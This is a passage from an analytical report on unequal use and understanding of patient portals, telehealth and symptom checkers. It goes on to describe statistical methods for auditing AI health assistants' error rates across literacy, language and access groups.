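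Language and literacy may matter most in combination. *Impact of Patient Portals on Asthma and Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease–Related Quality-of-Care*, a review, describes a study by Localio and colleagues in which 42% of English speakers and 56% of Spanish speakers did not use the portal. Among people with low literacy, 49% of English speakers and 69% of Spanish speakers did not use it. The published counts imply rates of about 39% and 42% among everyone else, so nearly all of the language gap came from people with low literacy. But each of the two Spanish-speaking groups had only about 26 people, so a few different answers would change this result.

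### Health literacy and digital skills

*Associations of Health Literacy and eHealth Literacy With Patient Portal Access* (Haessner, Abraham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent review of literacy and portals, covering 30 studies, 24 of them American. People with lower health literacy were less likely to set up an account or log in for the first time in all five studies that examined this. They were also less likely to look at test results in all three studies that measured it, and less likely to send messages in both studies that did.

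Results for using a portal at all were mixed, with five studies finding less use among people with lower health literacy and three finding more. Haessner and colleagues counted only the direction of each result, not its size or statistical significance. If literacy made no difference, five out of five studies would point towards lower use about one time in 32, but at least five out of eight would do so about a third of the time. The evidence is therefore reasonably good for enrolment but weak for general use.

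Digital skills predicted general use more consistently. Nine of ten studies found less use among people with lower eHealth literacy, the ability to find, judge and use health information online. It correlates only weakly with ordinary health literacy (0.29 in one meta-analysis that Haessner and colleagues cite). A patient may understand a cholesterol result but give up on resetting a password, or open the result easily without knowing what it means.

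### Test results that arrive before the doctor calls

Since April 2021, US rules against blocking health information have led most hospitals to release test results to patients as soon as the results are ready. Many patients now see a result before a clinician has explained it, much as they might read an AI assistant's answer on their own.

*Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals* (Richwine, Steitz and Everson, 2026) covers 6,045 adults who had received test results in the year before a 2024 national survey. The last row of the table multiplies the share of patients who saw a result early by the share of that group who did not understand it well.

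| | No high school diploma | College degree | Lowest digital literacy | Highest digital literacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at results in the portal | 36% | 82% | 56% | 81% |
| Did so before hearing from a clinician | 31% | 71% | 46% | 69% |
| Of these, understood the results well or very well | 62% | 69% | 53% | 77% |
| **Share of all patients who saw a result early and did not understand it well** | **12%** | **22%** | **22%** | **16%** |

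College graduates were almost twice as likely as people without a high school diploma to face a result they did not understand, because far more of them looked. The 62% is uncertain because only 93 people without a diploma had seen a result early. But even at the bottom of its confidence interval, the share in the last row would be about 16%, still lower than for graduates.

The ranking reverses for digital literacy. People with low digital literacy looked at the results less often, but they were so much less likely to understand what they saw that more of them ended up confused. So lower use can protect one disadvantaged group but not another, as in the break-even calculations for assistants.

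These figures rely on people's own ratings of how well they understood, so a confident reader who misread a result would count as understanding it. People who rate their computer skills highly may also rate their understanding highly, which would exaggerate the gap in understanding between people with high and low digital literacy.

*Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results* reports that 96% of 8,139 patients at four academic medical centres preferred to get their results immediately, even before their clinician had seen them. *Patient Anxiety About Immediately Released Laboratory Test Results* (Suresh, Steitz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 13,898 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center who had recently looked at results. Only 4.6% felt more worried afterwards. Tests that might diagnose cancer were associated with increased worry, but abnormal results in general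 were not.

The Vanderbilt findings are reassuring about the patients who took part, but 99% of them spoke English and only 127 were on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Another limitation is that the study measured worry, so a patient who felt relieved after mistaking an abnormal kidney result for a normal one would count as a success.

Some patients never see their test results. The review *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* describes a study of portal records in which 33% of Black patients looked at their laboratory results, compared with 51% of white patients and 58% of Asian patients. In another study, patients who did not speak English and those with public or no insurance were also less likely to look. Patients who don't look could be harmed if the clinic fails to follow up an abnormal result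 that they would have noticed, but counts of views can't measure how often that happens.

### Do less educated patients gain more from their notes?

Many US clinics also let patients read their clinicians' visit notes. Walker, Leveille and colleagues (2019), in *OpenNotes After 7 Years*, surveyed 22,947 patients who had read their notes at three health systems. The notes were very important for preparing for visits according to 65% of those with a high school education or less, compared with 46% of those with a master's or doctoral degree. After adjustment for age, health and other characteristics, the less educated group was 1.37 times as likely to say so. Patients who usually spoke another language at home also valued the notes more than English speakers did.

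Under the knowledge-gap hypothesis, the most educated readers should have gained the most. They may have needed the notes less because they already remembered what the doctor had said, while others relied on the written record. But the hypothesis is about knowledge, and Walker and colleagues asked people how important the notes were to them, not what they had learned.

Less educated readers were also more likely to find the notes very confusing (about 6% of those with a high school education or less, compared with 2.7% of those with the highest degrees). The same group can easily have both more benefit and more confusion, since people who find medical information difficult have more to gain from good explanations and more trouble with bad ones.

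The patients in the survey were an unusual group. Walker and colleagues invited only people who had used the portal, at a time when fewer than half of patients at each health system had registered. The survey was only in English, and 22% of those invited responded. At the Boston and Seattle sites, only about 5% of respondents had a high school education or less. People who had registered, used the portal and answered the survey in English were probably more determined, or had more help, than others with the same education.

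A group whose readers benefit more can also gain less overall if fewer of its members read their notes. If readers in one group are 1.37 times as likely to benefit as readers in another, the first group gains more overall only if its members are at least 73% as likely to read. In the 2024 survey, 58% of patients whose education ended with high school had looked at test results in a portal, which is 71% of the rate among college graduates. For patients without a high school diploma, it was 44%. If note reading is about as uneven, high school graduates as a group benefit roughly as much as college graduates, while people without a diploma benefit much less.

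*Perspectives of Spanish-Speaking Caregivers* reports that patients who prefer a language other than English enrol in portals less than English speakers but are about as interested in them. Lack of interest therefore doesn't seem to explain the language gap in enrolment. This fits the idea of intervention-generated inequality, because people who might gain the most drop out at enrolment, before a portal can help them.

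### Video and telephone visits

Telehealth means seeing or speaking to a clinician remotely, usually by video or telephone. In a 2022 US survey, 27% of adults reported a video visit in the past year and another 12% reported using only the telephone, according to *Telehealth Use and Modality Choice Among US Adults*. The average age was 59 in the telephone-only group and 53 among video users.

Huang, Geracitano and colleagues reviewed 17 US studies in *How limited English proficiency impacts patient engagement with telemedicine* (2025). Seven studies looked at whether people used telehealth at all, and five of these found lower use among people with limited English. All seven studies that compared video with telephone found that patients with limited English were less likely to use video. In one Oregon study, the odds of using video were one-fifth as high for patients who preferred Spanish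 as for English speakers.

One exception was a national survey in which people with limited English had about 1.5 times the odds of using telehealth, but respondents answered online, so they were probably comfortable with technology. In *Explaining Racial/Ethnic Disparities in Telehealth Use with Different Levels of English Proficiency*, 44% of people with limited English had used telehealth, compared with 54% of others. However, those with limited English used it slightly more for primary care and acute problems, and less for mental health, where treatment is mostly conversation.

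The language gap in telehealth use has widened in percentage points but narrowed in relative terms. Huang and colleagues cite California data from 2015 to 2018, when 4.8% of adults with limited English and 12.3% of other adults had used telehealth in the past year. By 2021, after the pandemic had made remote visits ordinary, those figures had risen to 37% and 50%, according to *Telehealth Experience Among Patients With Limited English Proficiency* (Rodriguez, Khoong and colleagues, 2024). The gap grew from 7.5 to 13 percentage points, but people with limited English went from being 39% as likely as other adults to use telehealth to 74% as likely. The same data could therefore be cited to show that telehealth had widened inequality or that it had reduced it.

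Income seems to matter less than education for telehealth use. *Sociodemographic Determinants of Telemedicine Uptake Among Adults in the United States* used national data from 2021 to 2023. People with high incomes had 1.42 times the odds of using telehealth of people with low incomes, but after adjustment this fell to 1.10, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. College graduates still had about twice the odds of people with a high school education or less. Uninsured people had about a third of the odds of insured people, as one would expect for a service that charges patients.

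People with low health literacy are also less likely to use video. *Patient factors associated with telehealth quality and experience among adults* reports that, among 258 patients whose health literacy had been tested, 24% of those with inadequate literacy had their latest remote visit by video, compared with 45% of those with adequate literacy. Where patients went for care may explain some of this gap, because the comparison did not adjust for it and only 16% of remote visits at federally funded community health centres were by video, compared with 40% at an academic centre.

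### Is a telephone visit worse care?

Patients with limited English may have good reasons to prefer the telephone, although these studies often treat less use of video as a disadvantage. In California, 32% of video users with limited English said their experience was worse than an in-person visit, compared with 26% of other video users. Rodriguez and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups for telephone visits. They suggest that bringing an interpreter into a video visit may be difficult.

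The evidence on interpreters is inconsistent. In one study in the review by Huang and colleagues, new patients who preferred Spanish had lower odds of a remote visit than English speakers, but patients who used an interpreter had higher odds than those who did not. In another study, at a Wisconsin cancer centre, patients who needed an interpreter had 0.4 times the odds of using telehealth. Clinics may differ in how easily they can bring an interpreter into a call.

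*Exploring the experiences and preferences of South Asian patients' of primary care*, a study in England, found that patients with limited English or their relatives often preferred a family member to a professional interpreter. The family member knew the patient's history and could raise things the patient had forgotten. Participants also worried that remote appointments would remove gestures and other cues. Patients who chat with an AI assistant in their first language don't need to find an interpreter, but they lose the same cues.

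### Missed diagnoses in remote care

Payne, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *Patient safety in remote primary care encounters*, provide some of the clearest evidence of harm. They examined 95 UK safety incidents, drawn from complaints, legal claims and other reports. Nearly all involved the telephone. In one case, altered to protect privacy, a doctor spoke to the older sister of a feverish 16-year-old girl, said it was probably glandular fever and advised rest, but the girl died of sepsis.

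Patients who had difficulty communicating seemed especially vulnerable, as did those with vague symptoms or complicated existing illnesses. This fits the idea that the same remote service is more dangerous for some people than for others. But Payne and colleagues did not know how many remote consultations each group had, so they could not calculate incident rates. They describe serious incidents as extremely rare. Complaints and claims probably also miss many incidents among people who struggle to communicate, because complaining is harder for them.

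The researchers also followed 12 general practices to learn why things usually went right. Safety often depended on individual staff who took the initiative, spoke up or found a solution for a particular patient. A receptionist who hears that a caller is out of breath can interrupt a doctor, even if the caller asked only for a routine appointment.

### Web search and symptom checkers

Web search resembles an AI assistant more than a portal does, because people can use it without enrolling and without involving a clinician. Yet more than two decades after health websites became common, Pasquini and colleagues still found a large education gap in their use.

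In *Low Health Literacy and Evaluation of Online Health Information* (2015), Diviani and colleagues reviewed 38 articles and concluded that people with low health literacy were less able to evaluate online health information and trusted it less. Lower trust may have protected some of them from bad pages but also kept them away from good ones. People may be less suspicious of an assistant's fluent, personal answer than of a cluttered website.

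Early health websites covered important facts poorly in English and worse in Spanish. For *Health Information on the Internet* (2001), Berland and colleagues had physicians check whether sites covered the most important facts about breast cancer, childhood asthma, depression and obesity. The English sites left out 24% of these facts entirely, and the Spanish sites left out 53%. All the English sites and 86% of the Spanish ones required at least a high school reading level, far above the recommended sixth-grade level. These figures are from 2000, and Spanish pages have surely improved since.

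Symptom checkers make it easier than web search to give relevant details, because they prompt users for them. Someone who wouldn't think to mention a new medicine may still tick a box about it. Ada, which improved people's decisions in the experiment by Kopka and colleagues, works this way.

Structured questions can also lead to a wrong assessment. Payne and colleagues describe a woman, 28 weeks pregnant, who rang the NHS advice line about leaking urine. The call handler followed the questions for urinary problems, and neither the handler nor a clinician realised that her waters had broken. An AI assistant could in principle connect the leak with the pregnancy, because it isn't limited to a fixed script.

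Some people can't even reach the questions in an online triage system. In a complaint to NHS England, a woman said her elderly father could not use the one at his GP surgery. When he rang the surgery, staff sent him back to the website and told him to ask a relative to fill in the form.

### What carries over to assistants

The barriers that stop people from starting to use portals mostly do not apply to AI assistants. People can use ChatGPT without a hospital offering it to them, and a Vietnamese speaker who can't get past a portal's English login page can type a question in Vietnamese. Forecasts based on portals would therefore overstate how far disadvantaged groups will lag in using assistants. In the Australian survey, people with limited health literacy already used ChatGPT for health more than others did.

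That is good for access, but it removes a form of protection. People without a high school diploma were less likely than graduates to see a test result that confused them, because most of them never opened the portal. If they used a portal as much as graduates did, and understood results no better than they do now, about 27% of them would see a result early and not understand it well, compared with 22% of graduates. An assistant that is equally easy for everyone to open could similarly expose more people without a diploma to its errors.

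The gap in understanding is probably only partly carried over to AI assistants, because an assistant can explain a laboratory report in plainer words and answer follow-up questions, while a portal shows every patient the same report. Walker and colleagues' survey suggests that less educated people would value this help. It also suggests that satisfaction is a poor guide to safety, because the group that valued the notes most was also the most likely to find them confusing.

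Unequal use of portals can affect the quality of an assistant's advice. ChatGPT Health did better when given findings such as lab results, and people who never enrolled in a portal may have none to give it. Some of the inequality that portals created may therefore persist among people with equal access to the same assistant.

The findings about harm apply least to AI assistants. A laboratory result in a portal is nearly always correct, and the main danger is that the patient misreads it or never sees it. The clinician who ordered the test also has the result and is responsible for following it up. An assistant's answer may be wrong, and usually no professional knows that the patient has read it. The low rate of increased worry at Vanderbilt is therefore weak evidence about the safety of assistants, even for the well-insured English speakers who made up nearly all of that study.

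## Measuring error rates group by group

The portal surveys could compare graduates with other patients because they asked people about their education. A company that runs an AI assistant usually knows much less about its users. It may find that 2% of its health answers contain a consequential error and still not know whether people with limited health literacy get these errors more often than everyone else.

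To measure error rates by group, the company has to choose the groups, sample conversations from each, have someone grade them, compare the error rates and decide how big a gap calls for action. It should decide how to do each step before anyone looks at the data, because with enough groups and enough ways of comparing them, an analyst can nearly always find a gap or make one disappear.

### Choosing the groups

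Health literacy, language proficiency and access to clinicians are natural groupings to start with, but language needs finer divisions than the other two. On exam questions, leading models do about as well in Spanish as in English but noticeably worse in Zulu. An average for all languages other than English would mostly reflect Spanish and hide that gap. People who write in weak English also need their own group, because their problem is that their questions are vague, not that the model handles their language badly.

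The person typing is not always the patient. A daughter may ask in fluent English about a father who speaks only Vietnamese. The quality of the answer depends partly on her English, but anyone is less likely to catch an error if he has little access to a doctor. A scheme that records only the account holder's details would put this conversation in the safest group.

The groups also overlap, which makes gaps between them easy to misread. In the 2007 California survey, low health literacy was 31 percentage points more common among adults with limited English than among English speakers. If low health literacy added one percentage point to the error rate and limited English added nothing, people with limited English would still have an error rate about 0.3 points higher, because more of them have low health literacy. A company that responded by improving its translations would not address the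 cause. Comparing people with the same health literacy but different language proficiency avoids this mistake, but the groups are smaller.

### Tests before release and samples of live conversations

Before releasing a model, a company can give it several versions of the same medical problem and compare the answers. Nobody gets hurt, the testers know what a good answer looks like, and they can include emergencies that would rarely turn up in a sample of real conversations. The gaps between groups in these tests can be large. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), a decision aid for antidepressants retrieved the correct item first 81.9% of the time for simulated patients with proficient health literacy, but 47.6% for those with limited literacy.

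The size of the measured gap depends partly on how testers write the simulated patients. In *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests AI systems that explain hospital discharge instructions, a simulated patient with low health literacy misreads dosing intervals, relies heavily on family and hides confusion by nodding or agreeing. Some real patients with low health literacy do all of these things, but many do not, so the test may show a wider gap than real use would. Testers can make a simulation more realistic by building it around an existing service. *SIM-UT* (2026) does this for three WhatsApp health chatbots whose users mostly do not speak English as a first language, including one in South Africa that helps teachers recognise hearing loss in children.

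Live conversations contain the questions people really ask, including the ones that leave out important facts. But a grader can see only what the user typed. If a man asks about dizziness without mentioning his new blood pressure tablets, a grader can fault the assistant for not asking about medicines but can't know that the tablets caused the dizziness. Live conversations also end before any harm appears.

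OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card, the safety document published with the model, estimates how often the model would produce disallowed content, using de-identified messages that resemble ordinary traffic. A company could estimate medical errors the same way by running users' recent health questions through a new model before release. This works best for the first question in a conversation, because the user's later messages were replies to the old model.

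A live sample should also cover the whole product. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that among people with early access to the dedicated health feature, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside it. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions to ChatGPT, selecting the health feature each time. The feature failed to activate for eight of the questions, all about somebody else's health. A company that sampled only from the feature would miss many parents and carers.

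Tests before release are better for finding out which mistakes a model makes, while samples of real use are better for finding out how often each group encounters them. A company that ran only pre-release tests could report no gap between groups simply because its simulated patients were too articulate.

### How a provider could know who is asking

The simplest method is to ask a random sample of users the question about confidence with medical forms, which takes a few seconds to answer. Many would skip it, and those who do may be the people who find forms hardest. Users might also reasonably wonder what the company will do with the answer. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) notes that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, does not cover consumer health apps. An answer given to a chatbot therefore has less legal protection than the same answer given to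 a clinic.

A paid panel of volunteers would give much better information. Members could take a proper health literacy test, say which languages they read well and whether they have a regular doctor, and agree to let clinicians read their health conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella have shown that people will share complete ChatGPT histories for money. But volunteers tend to be keen users, and someone who knows a clinician will read the conversation may not ask about a sexually transmitted infection.

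Collecting language settings costs the company nothing and reveals little that it doesn't already have. The settings work well for comparing Spanish with English conversations, but they can't identify someone who uses English with difficulty. A single message can also mix languages. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, describe the messages of pregnant women in India as short, vague and often a mixture of languages.

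Location could help in studying access by showing whether someone lives far from a hospital. It is a much poorer guide to literacy or language, because most neighbourhoods contain people who differ in both. Precise location is also sensitive when combined with a health question. In a small town, a rare language and a rare disease may be enough to identify someone.

Finally, the company could have software guess a user's literacy from the way they write. This would cover everyone without interrupting them, but it could also assess them without their knowledge. Few people would want a company to record that they read badly, particularly if the guess is wrong and they never learn of it. OpenAI already does something similar with age, applying special safety rules to users it predicts are under 18.

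A panel of consenting users is probably the best main source of data on literacy and access, supplemented by language settings across all traffic to watch for changes. The company should hide the labels from graders, delete them after the analysis, publish results only for groups above a minimum size, and promise not to use the labels for advertising. The panel would miss some of the people who matter most, but the problems with guessing every user's literacy and access are harder to see.

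### What wrong labels do to a gap

Suppose 3% of answers to people with limited English contain a consequential error, compared with 2% for everyone else, and a company guesses who has limited English. Among the people it labels as having limited English, a share p really do. Among the people it labels as proficient, a share q have limited English as well. If the mislabelled people are otherwise typical of their true groups, then

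**Observed gap = true gap × (p − q)**

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, the error rate in the labelled group is 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 2%, or 2.6%. For everyone else it is 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 2%, or 2.1%. The measured gap is therefore half a percentage point, while the true gap is one point.

Labels that are nearly always right can do just as much damage when the group is small. Suppose 5% of users belong to the group, and the software correctly labels 90% of them and 95% of everyone else, or about 95% of users overall. So many users are outside the group that they make up just over half of those labelled as members, and p − q is only 0.48. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds the same kind of shrinkage when insurers guess customers' race, even if the guesses are accurate overall.

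A company that knows p and q can recover the true gap by dividing the observed gap by p − q. It could learn both numbers by comparing its guesses about members of a panel with what they report about themselves. If it has no true labels for anyone, it generally can't determine the true gap unless strong assumptions hold, according to *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019).

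The correction fails if mistakes in labelling are related to errors in the answers, which is a serious problem for guesses based on writing. Suppose the assistant makes errors in 4% of answers to vague messages and 2% of answers to clear ones, whoever writes them, and the software labels everyone who writes vaguely as having low literacy. The observed gap is two percentage points. If 60% of people with low literacy write vaguely, compared with 10% of others (again p = 0.6 and q = 0.1), their true error rates are 3.2% and 2.2%. The true gap is one point, so the labels have doubled it instead of halving it. Dividing the observed gap by p − q would increase it to four points.

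Research on mortgage lending has found similar overestimates, which *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) attributes partly to assigning each person to a group whenever a predicted probability passes a cut-off. So a gap between guessed groups, whether small or large, does not prove that the true gap is similar in size. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) advises trusting such estimates only when the guesses are good and the true gap is small, but the true gap is what the estimates are meant to measure.

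Random mistakes are much easier to deal with, and a company could add them on purpose to protect privacy. A user's phone could report the wrong answer to the literacy question one time in ten, so that nobody could be certain of a user's answer from a single record. If 20% of users have limited literacy, p − q would be about 0.67, and the company could correct for it exactly because it chose the error rate. It would need a sample a little more than twice as large.

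### How many conversations to grade

Consequential errors are uncommon, so comparing their rates takes a lot of conversations. The standard formula for the number needed in each group is

**n ≈ 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²**

where a and b are the two error rates. The 7.85 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real gap while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For rates of 2% and 3%, n is about 3,800. If mislabelling shrinks these to 2.1% and 2.6%, it rises to about 14,400.

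If the smaller group sends 5% of messages, a company that samples at random has to draw about 76,000 conversations to get 3,800 from that group. Grading them all would waste most of the effort on the majority. A company that can label conversations by group before grading them can oversample the smaller group, taking 3,800 from each and grading 7,600 in total. To estimate the overall error rate, it then has to weight the groups by their real shares of traffic. Otherwise, error rates of 2% for the majority and 3% for the smaller group would average to 2.5%, when the true figure is 2.05%.

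ChatGPT could easily supply enough conversations, since more than 300 million people a week use it for health questions. Noora Health, which receives 50,000 questions a month, would need about six weeks of messages. Clinicians' time is scarcer than conversations. If three clinicians each spent five minutes on every conversation, 7,600 conversations would take 1,900 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. A large company could afford that. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians have already reviewed more than 700,000 example answers, and this study would add about 23,000 reviews.

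Several conversations from one person carry less information than the same number from different people. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's volunteers averaged 12 health conversations each. If conversations from the same person are slightly correlated (0.05), the number of conversations needed rises by about half, to 5,900 per group. A panel would then need around 500 people in each group, no more than many ordinary surveys have.

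Error rates are harder to measure for combinations of groups. If 1% of traffic comes from people who have low literacy, limited English and no regular doctor, a random sample would need 380,000 conversations to include 3,800 from this group. A panel could recruit such people directly, for instance through community clinics. Otherwise the company may have to pool several months of data, and by then it will probably have replaced the model. OpenAI released new default models for free users in both March and May 2026.

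### Who grades the answers

Graders should read the whole conversation, since an assistant may later correct itself or ask for a missing fact. They should not know which group the user belongs to. Because clinicians disagree, more than one should grade each conversation. Gourabathina and colleagues took the majority view of three physicians on each case and never showed a physician two versions of the same case.

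When errors are rare, even a careful grader can raise more false alarms than correct flags. If 2% of answers contain an error, a grader who catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of good answers will flag about 3.6% of all answers, and more than half of those flags will be wrong.

Differences in grading accuracy between groups matter most when an AI model does the grading, which is tempting because there are so many conversations. Suppose an AI grader wrongly flags 2% of good answers in English but 3% in Swahili. Even if the answers were equally good in both languages, the results would show a gap of about one percentage point, as large as the gap the company set out to detect. Or suppose the grader never flags a good answer but catches 80% of errors in English and only half in Swahili. True error rates of 2% in English and 3% in Swahili would then be measured as 1.6% and 1.5%, making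 the Swahili answers look slightly better. Checking the grader only against English-speaking doctors would reveal neither problem, so clinicians have to check it separately in each language.

Evidence on AI graders supports such checks. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, finds moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, but agreement varies widely by task, scoring rule and model. In a comparison described in *AI Consilium* (2026), the best of five AI graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. The AI grader in HealMed hardly agreed with experts in Japanese, even though the language has plenty of training data.

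High agreement between AI graders and people can be misleading. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which raw agreement ranged from 68% to 99%. If only 2% of answers contain a consequential error, a grader that approves every answer will agree with clinicians 98% of the time. The useful figures are the share of real errors a grader catches and the share of good answers it wrongly flags.

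AI and clinicians can divide the work. If an AI grader flags 5% of 3,800 conversations, clinicians could review all 190 of those plus a random tenth of the rest, or about 550 in total. The random tenth is for estimating how many errors the AI missed. It might contain only two or three, so the estimate would be rough, and the company would need to draw more conversations to compensate.

The grading criteria need to suit the language too. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) covers conversations in Nepali, and its criteria include whether the chatbot replied in the language of the question. The answers were accurate 62.1% of the time, but 43.8% of the accurate ones had some other fault. Not all of those faults would be consequential errors, but an accurate reply in a language the user can't read could well be one, and a grader using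 an English checklist might not check for it.

### When the same question gets different answers

An assistant's answer to the same question can change each time it is asked, and can also depend on whether the question is sent through an app or an API, which lets software query the model directly. Most researchers use an API, while the public uses an app. Pu and colleagues compared the two in 2026 by asking each of their 50 questions three times through each, always in a new conversation with no stored memories or medical records.

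| Model and route | Answers that asked for more information | Average length (words) | US school grade needed to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, API | 54% | 268 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.3, ChatGPT | 76% | 377 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.3, ChatGPT Health | 91% | 373 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.4, API | 77% | 425 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.4, ChatGPT | 52% | 451 | 11.8 |

Testing through the API would have underestimated how well ChatGPT asked for missing details with GPT-5.3 and overestimated it with GPT-5.4. The difference changed direction between two successive models, so no fixed correction can convert API results into app results.

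Most of the variation in medical content was between repeated attempts, and the route (API or ChatGPT) added little. Pu and colleagues measured overlap, the share of all items in two answers that appear in both. For diagnoses, tests, treatments and referrals not mentioned in the question, overlap averaged about 65% between repeated GPT-5.3 answers by the same route and about 62% between the API and ChatGPT. The web pages that GPT-5.4 cited overlapped by 17% or 18% between repeated attempts. For the levels of care an answer mentioned, overlap between attempts was around 70% to 75%, and changing the route made no significant difference.

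Pu and colleagues did not grade the answers for errors, so their study can't show how often chance decides whether a user gets a dangerous answer. Two answers can mention different tests and both be sound, or both mention the emergency department but differ on whether to go now or if things get worse.

Asking each question only once is risky. If an assistant makes a certain error on 30% of attempts, a single attempt will miss it 70% of the time, and three attempts will still miss it about a third of the time. Single attempts also make comparisons between groups unreliable. Suppose a plain and a technical version of a question each get a bad answer on 30% of attempts. In 42% of pairs, one version will get a good answer and the other a bad one, even though the wording makes no difference. An auditor has to measure how much answers to an identical question vary before attributing a difference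 to the user's wording. Auditors also need to ask a wide range of questions, because repeating one doesn't show how the assistant answers the others.

Different groups may also use different models. During the study, everyone could use GPT-5.3, but only paying subscribers could use GPT-5.4. If people with low incomes mostly use the free model, an audit that gives both models the same questions and averages the results will miss a gap in error rates caused by the subscription price.

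### Which measure of the gap to use

Once the company has an error rate for each group, it can compare the rates by their difference or their ratio, look only at the highest rate, or give serious errors more weight. A new model can be better on one of these measures and worse on another. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 answers, proficient English | 40 | 10 |
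| Errors per 1,000 answers, limited English | 60 | 25 |
| Of the errors with limited English, severe | 1 | 5 |
| **Difference** | **20** | **15** |
| **Ratio** | **1.5** | **2.5** |
| **Rate in the worst-off group** | **60** | **25** |
| **Severity-weighted rate, limited English** | **79** | **120** |

The new model makes far fewer errors for both groups, and the difference between their error rates has shrunk. But the ratio of those rates has risen from 1.5 to 2.5, because errors fell by a larger proportion for people with proficient English. A newspaper could truthfully report that the update had made the assistant more unequal. Keeping the old model for that reason would give people with limited English 35 more errors per 1,000 answers.

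A better objection is that the new model has a higher severity-weighted error rate for people with limited English when each severe error counts as 20 minor ones. If a severe error counts as fewer than about ten minor ones, the new model has the lower rate. Because the comparison depends on the weight, clinicians and patients should choose it before seeing the results.

The severity-weighted rate in the worst-off group is the most useful of these measures for deciding whether to release a model, because it comes closest to the harm those people would suffer. The ratio is useful for working out who bears more of the errors, as in the break-even calculations based on Pew's figures. No single number serves both purposes. Xu and colleagues' index could cancel out opposite gaps, and the Prompt Equity Score doesn't account for which group does worse.

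The worst group's observed error rate tends to overstate its true rate. If ten groups all have a true error rate of 2% and the company grades 500 conversations from each, the highest of the ten observed rates will typically be about 3% by chance. The company should test a fresh sample from the group that looks worst before concluding that its error rate is higher than the others'.

### When to act

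A threshold should account for both the size of the gap and how sure the company is of it. If a company fails only when a gap is statistically significant, it can pass by grading very few conversations. It would be better to make the company show that the gap is small, for example that each group's error rate is less than one percentage point above the rate for everyone else, with the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference below that limit. If the true rates were both 2%, grading about 3,100 conversations per group would give the company an 80% chance of passing. A company that graded 200 would almost certainly fail, so it would have a reason to grade more.

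If a grader finds an error like the advice about herpes and breast milk, the company should correct it at once, whichever group the user belongs to. It doesn't need statistics to justify the correction.

A company that tests one group every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if no gap exists. With ten groups, it should expect about six false alarms a year. Testing each group at the 0.5% level would keep the monthly chance of any false alarm across all ten at about 5%, but each group's sample would have to grow from 3,800 to about 6,500.

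Another option is to confirm each alarm with a new sample. If both samples have to show a significant gap in the same direction, false alarms fall to about one test in 800, but the chance of detecting a real gap also falls, from 80% to 64%. For severe errors, that loss outweighs the benefit, and the company would do better to start fixing the problem after the first alarm.

### What companies and health systems publish

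In June 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of health answers with at least one possible factual error had fallen by 71% in two months, based on billions of messages a week. It did not publish the share itself, so the fall could have been from 7% to 2% or from 0.7% to 0.2%. It also did not break the figure down by language or group. If errors were equally common across all traffic at the start, a 75% fall in 95% of the traffic and no improvement in the other 5% would also produce an overall fall of about 71%.

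OpenAI publishes its models' scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded against criteria written by physicians. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives overall scores, such as 58.3 out of 100 for Astra and 57.0 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A breakdown by group would need care because the scoring includes a length adjustment that favors shorter answers. If plainly worded questions got answers 250 characters shorter, the adjustment would add about 1.5 points, more than the 1.3-point difference between the two models, and could hide the loss of useful content.

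The same system card tests Astra on conversations where users had reported a factual error. This is a sensible way to find hard cases, but, like Gallup's question about unsafe advice, it probably underrepresents users with low health literacy.

OpenAI publishes separate results for one group, users under 18. The *GPT-5.6 August Update* introduced the tests, and the Astra card reports improvements in all six categories, including self-harm and eating disorders. The tests measure whether the model follows safety rules for teenagers, not whether its medical advice is right. Still, they show that a company can define a group, write standards for it and publish the results with every major model.

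Developers also test for bias, but separately from health. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* card lists HealthBench in one section and an evaluation of "first person fairness" in another. The bias section of an Anthropic system card from June 2026 covers political even-handedness, a question-answering benchmark and election integrity. No major developer appears to publish a rate of consequential health errors for people with limited literacy, limited English or poor access to clinicians.

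Outside researchers can't easily fill the gap. *InclusionMed* (2026) considered 388 benchmarks for a collection meant to reflect diverse healthcare needs, kept four, and added a new one. None of the five mainly tests answers to patients or the public. The team dropped HealthBench because it no longer separated leading models well, and XLingHealth, a multilingual test, because scores had reached the ceiling. OpenAI also says HealthBench is approaching its limit and recommends a newer version for measuring progress, but that version consists of questions from clinicians.

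Health systems are in a better position to compare groups because they often have a patient's preferred language, insurance and address on record. None seems to have published error rates by group for an assistant that patients use. They and their partners do publish who took part in their studies. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 patients at a primary care clinic talked to Google's AMIE system before an urgent care visit. Just over half reported high health literacy, and 86% spoke English at home. About 14 spoke another language at home, and if the system made a consequential error in 3% of conversations, a group that size would probably not encounter one.

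## Tracing harm after the conversation, and who must look for it

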